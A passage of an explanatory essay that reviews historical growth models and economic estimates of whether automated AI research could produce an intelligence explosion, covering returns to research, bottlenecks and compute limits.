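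### Jumps and random shocks

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson instead models two million years of estimated world output as three eras of roughly exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. In a revised version from 2000, the economy doubles about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, the economy would double every week or two. Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a speedup within the next century.

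"Weakly" is the right word, because the pattern contains only two jumps. The fitted rate for industry is also faster than any yet observed, because Hanson treats the present economy as still in transition from farming. The forecast also depends on the method. Hanson (1998), in a June message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the present doubling time at 15 years and the next at between a month and four years.

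Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returns to continuous acceleration but adds chance. It models world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 as a process in which a larger economy tends to grow faster, while random shocks, such as plagues and wars, push output up or down. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations.

The feedback works through investment. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people reinvest enough to double everything, output quadruples, because twice as many inputs are each twice as productive. Output of four then pays for four times as much investment, which triples the inputs and technology from two units to six and raises output ninefold, to 36.

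Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance of never exploding is 1 in 10^69. These figures assume that the model has the right structure. Roodman reads the infinities as signs of instability, not as literal forecasts. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, one simulation explodes and then collapses. A new version of the paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), keeps the median of 2047 and contrasts it with the more conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

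| Forecast | Data | Shape | Projected date | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1–1958 | Hyperbola | 2026 | Failed |
| Hanson | World output, two million years | Exponential eras with jumps | New era within a century | No jump yet |
| Kurzweil | Computing and historical milestones | Faster than exponential | 2045 | Computing now doubles more slowly than he projected |
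| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC–2019 | Hyperbola with random shocks | 2047 (median) | Growth below the curve |

The world economy is already growing more slowly than Roodman's model implies. The curve behind the 2047 date implies growth of more than 8% a year by 2026, but actual growth is around 3%. Roodman had noticed the problem himself when he fitted the model only to earlier data and used it to predict the next observation. All four observations since 1990 were lower than predicted.

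### Why growth stopped accelerating

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), Alexander places the break around 1960 and attributes it to people having fewer children. For most of history, richer societies raised more children. As countries industrialised, fewer children died, schooling made each child more expensive, and women gained other opportunities and better contraception. As a result, richer people began having fewer children. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today.

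This broke one link in Kremer's loop. New ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer sped up growth in the number of people who could have ideas. Kremer allowed for this in 1993 with a fuller version of his model, in which population growth eventually declines as incomes rise.

The timing and direction of the changes support this explanation. As population growth slowed, incomes rose and people lived longer. If humanity had run out of ways to feed itself, incomes should have fallen and death rates risen. Von Foerster and colleagues had identified the necessary change, an average family of just over two children, though they expected it to require deliberate control.

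In the richest countries, however, the acceleration ended long before 1960. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate for about 150 years. He attributes both this and the earlier acceleration to the feedback loop between output and population, which weakened as birth rates fell. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* similarly argues that steady growth since 1880 is unsurprising once extra output stops producing extra people. World totals could keep accelerating until the 1960s because industry and lower death rates were still spreading to poorer countries.

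On this account, the plateau happened because the feedback loop was cut, not because ideas ran out. That is mostly right, but diminishing returns still matter. American research effort grew faster than world population ever has, because a rising share of people went into research, but growth didn't accelerate because research was also getting harder. The old loop had more than offset this growing difficulty by making the population grow faster and faster.

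### Was there ever a smooth trend?

The demographic explanation assumes that the slowdown interrupted a long acceleration, but the evidence for that acceleration is weaker than the graphs suggest. Roodman's first data point, for 10,000 BC, is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, so it is only a rescaled population estimate. Hanson's series builds on figures from DeLong (1998), who inferred ancient incomes partly from population growth. These figures are therefore not independent evidence that population and output accelerated together.

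*Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the claim that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy. Roodman replied that strict proportionality is only one case. He estimates that doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half, which is enough for the economy to reach infinity eventually. But he conceded that, with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may be no more enlightening than informal debate.

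In the main rival account, growth was slow and irregular for most of history, then jumped once, with the Industrial Revolution, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with population size. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that the industrial era is much shorter than what came before and has had much faster growth, but leaves open whether continuous acceleration or a new kind of growth produced the change.

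Several results favour a jump. Roodman's model, fitted only to earlier data, underestimated the size of the economy in 1820, 1870 and 1913. Yakovenko finds that a different and much slower curve fits population before about 1693. That curve reaches infinity in the year 3130, and the Industrial Revolution made the date 1,100 years earlier. He attributes the change to fossil fuels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds three episodes of doomsday-type growth, the last from 1680 to 1966, with calmer periods between them.

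If growth comes in jumps, a few decades of steady growth don't break the trend, because steady growth is expected between jumps. The plateau is therefore not evidence against Hanson's forecast, but this also means that no period of steady growth can count against it until the century it covers is over.

### Where does an S-curve end?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected some of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used, but he reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, on which the pace of change has already peaked. He thinks exponential growth in nature and technology is generally the early part of an S-curve. His fit also implies that the universe is about halfway through its life, and lists of memorable events are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Any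 bias towards recent events undermines his forecast as much as Kurzweil's.

Modis could still be right that growth must level off, but the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where. In the standard version, the logistic curve,

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − level / ceiling).

No economic series is accurate enough to distinguish a ceiling on technology 100 times its present level from one 100,000 times that level. Suppose technology stands at 10 and initially grew by 2% a year. It would now grow by 1.98% a year if the ceiling were 1,000, and by 1.99998% if the ceiling were a million. The difference is about 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the revision that BLS made in March 2026 to average productivity growth since 2019.

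A visible slowdown helps to estimate the maximum only if the curve is logistic and nothing else caused the slowdown. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to more than a century of American census figures. It fitted very well and gave a maximum population of about 197 million. The United States passed that number in the 1960s and now has over 340 million people.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that new ones take over as old ones level off. For example, transistors replaced vacuum tubes when the tubes stopped shrinking. If five technologies in succession each improve computing a hundredfold before flattening, the total gain is ten-billion-fold, and the combined record looks like one long exponential. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* cites Moore's law among several examples of long-lasting exponential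 growth, and argues that we should expect at least exponential growth by default.

But a technology that reaches its limit may have no successor. Passenger jets have had no faster successor in service since Concorde retired in 2003. A chain of S-curves can also form part of a larger S-curve, which is how Modis describes history as a whole. So although a field can advance past the limit of one technology, we can't tell from past S-curves how many more will follow.

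### What the break refutes

The break refutes the claim that acceleration is a law of history that continues by itself. The population hyperbola has failed. Kurzweil's broader version is also very doubtful, since a pace of progress that doubled every decade would by now be about six times that of 2000, and productivity statistics show no such increase. Roodman's date has not arrived, but his model predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, so it cannot account for the fact that a larger economy no longer produces more people.

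The slowdown is weaker evidence against Kremer's mechanism than against the curves. The mechanism explains why growth could accelerate while research got harder, and why the acceleration stopped when births fell. It also implies that growth could accelerate again if something other than births turned output into researchers fast enough, as AI systems might. Because the historical trend no longer supports a Singularity, anyone who expects one now has to argue for that mechanism.

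## Would AI researchers escape the limit?

AI systems could multiply much faster than any human workforce, but they would be working on the same problems that people have found harder and harder. Thorstad argues that they would therefore meet diminishing returns too. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. People first catch the easily fooled fish near the surface. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks. He writes that this fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", and that bringing in artificial agents can't remove it.

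Thorstad gives farm research as one example. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on it by more than 60% after inflation, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Thorstad doesn't blame the researchers, because the easiest improvements had already been made. He grants that machines would handle large stocks of knowledge better than people do, which removes one cause of falling research productivity. But he thinks the main cause would remain, and that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

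Thorstad seems right that AI systems would face harder problems. A program that took over drug research tomorrow would find the easy drugs already discovered. But harder problems slow progress only if difficulty grows faster than the supply of research effort. Thorstad notes in a footnote that the claim of falling research productivity is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research artificial agents would supply. If every improvement to AI adds to that supply, research effort compounds along with difficulty.

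### Difficulty against research effort

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and run on a fixed stock of computing hardware, C. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much research. Research effort is then C × A. Putting this into the law of motion, in which λ measures how much of added parallel effort counts and β how fast research gets harder, gives

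growth rate of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now supplies more research effort, which raises growth through λ, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find, which lowers growth through β. The absolute gain per year is the growth rate times A, so it is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and is exponential if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving without limit, but more and more slowly.

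In two examples with λ = 1, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 10 months. If β is 0.5, each doubling requires about 1.41 times as much research as the one before (2^0.5). But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the second takes about 7 months. If β is 1.25, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much research, more than the doubled workforce can offset, so the second takes about 12 months and later ones take even longer.

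| β | r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 10, 7.1 and 5 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 10, 10 and 10 months | 100 months |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.38 times | 10, 11.9 and 14.1 months | 246 months |

Research productivity falls in every row. In the first row, the tenth doubling takes about 23 times as much research as the first doubling, so Thorstad is right that a modest decline compounds into a large one. But the workforce is 512 times as large by then, so it completes the tenth doubling in about two weeks.

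In the last row, progress slows from the start, but the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about twenty years, without any new hardware. An r below 1 therefore rules out acceleration through this loop but not very large improvements.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the first three doublings take 10, 8.4 and 7.1 months.

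The examples also assume that r never changes. With an r of 2, the model produces infinitely many doublings in about 34 months. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point, and when it falls matters a great deal. If it fell below 1 after five doublings, the software would have become 32 times as efficient in 28 months, and progress would then begin to slow.

Thorstad makes this point against Bostrom, who describes progress in AI as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement. Bostrom suggests, for example, that an AI trained on a small database could improve quickly by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. He accepts that there will be quick gains of this kind, but sees no reason to think they would be enough to make a machine superintelligent.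 It is fair to ask for evidence that r would stay high, but this argument doesn't show that r is low.

### What chips and the economy imply

Thorstad, like the economic review he cites, treats computer chips as a prime example of declining research productivity. The same data also give a very high r. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times in all. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about 4.17 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.17 gives an r of about 5. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, it would have grown far faster than the problems got harder.

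Estimates for the whole economy give the opposite result. Bloom and colleagues' β of about 3.1 implies an r of 0.32 if λ is 1. A loop with that r would slow down almost at once. If the first doubling took 10 months, the next would take about 43 months and the one after that about 15 years.

These two estimates differ by a factor of about sixteen, and neither transfers directly to AI software, which could resemble chips, the wider economy, or neither. Bloom and colleagues could measure progress in chips well partly because it has an obvious unit, and chips are also among the technologies that have improved fastest. The economy-wide figure averages over industries as different as software and hairdressing, and TFP also changes for reasons that have little to do with research.

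The condition that r must exceed 1 also holds only if doubling A doubles research effort, and nobody knows how much research ability an additional transistor provides. If research effort instead rises with A^k, growth accelerates when k × r is above 1. With the r of 5 from chips, k has to be only slightly above 0.2, so each doubling of chip density would have to increase research effort by about 15%. With an r of 0.32, k would have to be above 3, so each doubling of technology would have to multiply research effort more than eightfold.

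The estimate for the economy has a further weakness. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, reanalyzes Bloom and colleagues' figures for 1948 to 2014. The quickest method is to divide the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. TFP grew by 1.41% a year and effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Fitting a version of the law of motion with random shocks gave about 0.25.

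The methods agree reasonably well on r, but they can't separate its two components, λ and β. TFP and research effort rose together so closely that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations. The best fit puts β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with very large margins of error. The data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on TFP. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks a growing research workforce drove American TFP growth must have reasons other than these data.

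There are other reasons to think researchers matter, since it would be very odd if the thousands of engineers who worked on chips had made no difference to them. But the finding takes away some of the sceptics' evidence that ideas are getting much harder to find, and some of the optimists' evidence that more researchers would speed up growth.

### Yudkowsky's case against the human record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human research is a poor guide to machines that improve themselves. Like Branwen, he stresses that people have never redesigned their own brains. They used the gains from farming, science and computers to support larger populations and build better tools, but a machine could also use its gains to add hardware, run faster and improve the algorithms it thinks with.

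Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers solve problems of a certain difficulty, so faster engineers should speed up Moore's law.

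In Yudkowsky's simplest calculation, the engineers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, then 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. He doesn't trust these numbers, and the calculation assumes that chips never get harder to improve. But adding the diminishing returns from the historical record (λ = 1 and β = 0.2) only raises the total to about 42 months, with the first three doublings taking 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months. Both versions ignore the time it takes to build factories.

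Yudkowsky also gives the extreme case of a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human brain. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would get through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He asks whether anyone would still expect such minds to need a year and a half to design their next chip.

Sceptics can reply that nobody has observed the difficulty curve he relies on, whereas Moore's law is documented. Psychologists have found that people predict their own projects better when they look at how long similar ones took, which is called taking the outside view, than when they imagine the details. For example, asking when you finished your Christmas shopping last year works better than planning this year's in your head.

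Yudkowsky answers the outside view with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a pattern in past data can break down when the conditions that produced it change. For example, many economists had believed that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but in the 1970s both rose together. Replacing human researchers with machines would be a much larger change of conditions than any in the economic data.

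The Lucas critique seems the stronger consideration against extending a trend over time, whether the trend is Moore's law or slow productivity growth. It has less force against estimates of r, because these try to measure how difficult the research is rather than how fast people happened to do it. These estimates are close to what Yudkowsky proposes, which is that forecasters replace arguments from historical analogy with models of the returns on each kind of investment in thinking.

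He goes too far, though, in claiming that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion would also have prevented human engineers from improving computers exponentially. That would be true if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but it grew. Suppose r is 0.8 and human research effort grows by 10% a year. Technology then improves by 8% a year indefinitely, but a self-improving system on fixed hardware would slow down. So steady exponential progress by a growing human workforce doesn't show that machines would accelerate. His conclusion still holds for chips, because their r was well above 1.

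Machines might also have a higher r than people, because copies of a program wouldn't need ever longer training or become less able as their numbers grew. But the correction may be fairly small. A generous allowance for these two causes shrinks the fall in chip research productivity from 18-fold to about eightfold. The same allowance would raise r from about 5 to about 7 for chips and from 0.27 to about 0.36 for the whole economy. Neither change would carry r across 1, since it was already far above 1 for chips and would remain far below 1 for the economy.

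Copying could also lower r. Ten thousand copies of one program may have much the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so they might duplicate each other's work more than ten thousand different people would. If λ were half as large for copies as for people, r would be half as large too.

### Estimates for software

Direct evidence on software would be more useful than evidence on chips or the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved in public since 2013. The researchers converted its gains in Elo rating into equivalent reductions in computing power, counting about 99 points as a halving of the computing needed. They compared this series with measures of the effort that went into improving chess programs, and estimated an r of about 0.83.

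An r of 0.83 is just below the threshold, but the result depends on several choices. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and such a jump can distort estimates from a model that assumes smooth progress. The researchers therefore used models that allow sudden jumps. They found that seemingly technical assumptions about randomness in the data can substantially change the estimate of r.

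The choice of input is just as important. Research effort on chess could mean the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group often grows faster because it starts smaller. Suppose efficiency doubles four times while the narrow group doubles five times and the broad group doubles twice. Then r is 0.8 if we count the narrow group and 2 if we count the broad one.

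Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), programs that solve logic puzzles, and linear programming (a standard method of finding the best plan under constraints). They had much less data on these fields, so they started with broad assumptions about λ and β and updated them with the few observations available. This method shows how uncertain the estimates are but can't remove the uncertainty.

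The output of AI research is also hard to measure. Some researchers choose a test and a passing score, then track how much computing power a program needs to reach that score. Others fit a statistical model to data from many systems to estimate an average rate of progress. But a single number for software efficiency doesn't show how the gains vary. A new method may save a lot of computing power in large systems and hardly any in small ones, or help with only one narrow test.

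Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, apply the idea to AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that once AI has fully automated AI research, better algorithms and data alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because r for AI software is plausibly above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then asked how far such an explosion would go.

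Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for computer vision, about 1.4. They raise it because better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. They lower it because computing power for experiments grew along with the workforce in the historical data but would stay fixed in their scenario. Their central value is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) estimates a closely related quantity at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

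| What improves | Estimate of r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Weak evidence that the measured effort drove TFP |
| Chip density | about 5 | Transistors are not research ability |
| Stockfish | about 0.83 | One program, with an uncertain measure of effort |
| AI software (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2, from 0.4 to 3.6 | Relies heavily on computer vision and on judgement |

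The range of r for AI software includes values at which progress slows down and values at which it speeds up. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 10 months, the next two doublings take 28 and 80 months if r is 0.4, but about 6 and under 4 months if r is 3.6. At the central value of 1.2, they take 8.9 and 7.9 months, so progress accelerates, but only gradually at first.

These estimates also provide less independent support than you would expect from how many there are. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on data from Erdil and colleagues, so an error in those data would affect both papers too. All of the estimates also describe human researchers whose access to computing power was growing. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments, which could vary one input while holding the others fixed.

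Davidson and Houlden turn their estimate into a forecast by adding guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They think there is a 60% chance that AI systems would then fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and only a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. These figures leave out gains from new hardware. They call their model "extremely basic" and put little faith in its specific numbers.

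According to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a million-fold improvement in software could turn 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, into 30 million considerably more capable systems that think 120 times as fast. The extra copies and speed increase the amount of thinking only 4,000-fold. The rest of the gain must come from better thinking, which is the hardest part to convert into research effort.

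Estimates this close to 1 don't support confidence in either direction. But they all already allow for diminishing returns, so they undermine the claim that diminishing returns alone make acceleration very unlikely. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a recent assessment of the philosophers' objections, takes a similar middle position. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems enough to matter for safety.

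### When output buys more researchers

The analysis so far holds the amount of hardware fixed. In the wider economy, AI workers would also produce goods, and people could use the proceeds to build more machines and run more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that this loop can make growth accelerate even if r is well below 1.

In their model, AI can do all the work that people do, so output depends only on the level of technology, A, and the stock of machines, K, which includes the computers that AI workers run on:

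output = A × K^b

The exponent b measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows and technology stays the same. If b is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Growth accelerates if

r + b > 1

To see why, suppose the economy doubles both its stock of machines and its research effort. If b is 1, output doubles even without new ideas, because the economy can build a second copy of every factory and staff it with copies of the same AI workers. With an r of 0.32, the extra research also eventually makes technology about 25% better (2^0.32), so output rises 2.5-fold. Output has then grown more than the inputs it pays for, so the next doubling is easier to afford than the last.

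If b is 0.5, the same step multiplies output by only 1.41 × 1.25 = 1.76. Inputs have then grown more than output, so growth slows. The break-even value of b is 0.68, where the gains from machines and technology multiply to two.

Research gets harder in this loop too, as steeply as Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. But better technology no longer has to provide all the additional research effort, because much of it comes from building more of what already exists, which doesn't require new ideas.

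Today's economy falls well short of the condition. Roughly a third of income goes to the owners of machines, which suggests that b is about a third. It is this low because adding machines helps less and less when the number of workers stays the same. Adding an r of 0.32 gives about 0.65. AI workers would raise b because people could build workers as well as machines.

Kremer explains early human history with the same logic, with people in place of AI workers. If land accounts for a third of production, b is two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu take the model seriously partly because it fits this history, though they also give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than the number of workers.

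The wider loop is probably slower than the software loop, because building chip factories and power stations takes years. Yudkowsky illustrates how much such delays matter with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, but some appeared only after a delay, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, r and b determine whether growth accelerates, but not how long each round takes.

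Output could also grow very fast without any improvement in technology. Using hardware prices and a rough guess at how much computing a human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one AI worker might cost about $15,000. If such a worker were as productive as the average American, the economy could grow by more than 30% a year, doubling in less than three years, by reinvesting a fifth of its output, a share that many Western countries have reached. This growth would be exponential rather than hyperbolic, but still about ten times as fast as the world economy grows now.

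The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced to grow that fast. But hardware has been getting cheaper, which the calculation doesn't include.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by growth of this kind before 2100. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The model also requires AI that can replace people in nearly all kinds of work, including physical work. If AI were excellent at writing software but could not build or repair anything, b would be much closer to a third than to 1.

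## What could slow growth once AI does the research?

Growth could be slowed by bottlenecks, the steps that AI can't speed up. For example, if AI can write excellent programs but can't repair a machine, progress will be limited by how fast people can make the repairs. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of reading, coding and analysis, then 10 days for a laboratory experiment. If AI does the reading, coding and analysis instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it is only ten times faster. This limit comes from how the steps depend on each other, so it would remain even if ideas never got harder to find.

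### Weak links

Economists also call bottlenecks weak links. How much a weak link matters depends on how well other tasks can make up for it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is zero, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however many engines the factory has. If σ is between zero and one, doing more of the easy tasks helps somewhat, but the scarce ones still limit progress. If σ is above one, the scarce tasks set no limit, because enough of one task can replace another.

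The table shows the maximum research effort, as a multiple of what people achieve alone, if AI does unlimited amounts of its share of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | about 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The figures follow from a formula in Tadepalli's model of AI research:

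limit = (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

The tenfold limit in the opening example is the strictest case because it assumes no substitution between tasks (σ = 0). Even a little substitution raises the limit a great deal, and nobody has measured σ for AI research.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out how weak links affect growth. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every year and σ is zero, the limit doubles every year, so growth is exponential but doesn't accelerate. The tasks left to people hold back the total, as services do in Baumol's account. The three economists therefore emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti likewise argue that weak links restrain explosive growth.

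But if automation speeds up enough, it can overcome a bottleneck without ever removing it completely. Suppose AI needs 12 months to take over half of the remaining tasks, then 6 months for half of what is left, then 3, and so on. The limit set by the remaining tasks then rises past any number within 24 months, although people still have some tasks at every moment before that. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) study how the speed of automation affects growth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether better AI would automate the remaining tasks faster and faster. Past automation was gradual, but people carried it out, so it may not show how fast AI would do it.

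Davidson and Halperin's paper also gives a general condition for growth that depends on several feedback loops. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Besides the software loop, they count the loops in which AI earns money that pays for data and computing power. Growth accelerates only if the strengths of these loops add up to more than 1. Strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 would be enough together, though none would be enough on its own.

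Reinvesting money from AI can ease bottlenecks in computing power, but politics can interrupt this feedback loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

Weak links can also make a brief acceleration look like a lasting one. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost quickly falls by almost half, then hardly changes. Other improvements soon reach a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others.

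### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, combined weak links with the self-improvement loop in October 2026. The usual law of motion treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

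The new model divides research into many tasks. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed.

An explosion needs AI both to do every research task and to keep using computing power more efficiently. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 100 more. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, research effort can at most double, because the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. If efficiency instead rises without limit but AI can still do only 90% of the tasks, research effort stops at about 370 times its human level, assuming that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61.

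Both kinds of improvement also have to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios, each of which must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

The efficiency returns are the returns to research, r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns are harder to estimate, because no public list shows which AI research tasks machines can do. Tadepalli therefore starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If we know how working hours divide between short and long tasks, we can calculate how much more of the work is automated as the time horizon grows.

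| Input | Central value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) | Four estimates, pooled |
| Growth in research effort | 0.86 a year (2.4-fold) | Staff at leading AI companies |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 a year (6.9-fold) | METR's measurements since 2023 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 46% | An estimate that separates software from hardware |
| Human work automated when the horizon doubles | 60% of what is left | Human completion times on METR's tasks |
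| σ | 0.61 | Epoch AI's model of automation |

With these values, the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both central estimates are above 1, but both intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing the six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The draws came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share.

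Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency grows. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The central value for this growth depends on a judgement about how to weight four estimates. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, and the other is only 0.09. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the highest, which comes from the falling price of running open models, and a sixth to each of the rest. Equal weights would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.92, just below the threshold.

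The capability returns are less certain than they look. The estimate of how research hours divide between short and long tasks rests on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last months. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Still, there is some room for error, because with the other inputs at their central values, the condition holds as long as each doubling of the time horizon automates at least 23% of the remaining human work, and the estimate is 60%.

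The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power they would need for experiments or for training new models. Adding this could make an explosion harder. Two other simplifications could make the model too pessimistic about an explosion. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue as only more efficient at that task, and it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't cover fully automated research.

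### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models. If a company automated its researchers without buying more chips, it might have a million of them waiting for the same computers. But better researchers could get more out of each experiment, for example by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power.

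If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is above 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1, fixed hardware limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require research to get easier as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could see how companies responded. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with a 2% rise in computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2.

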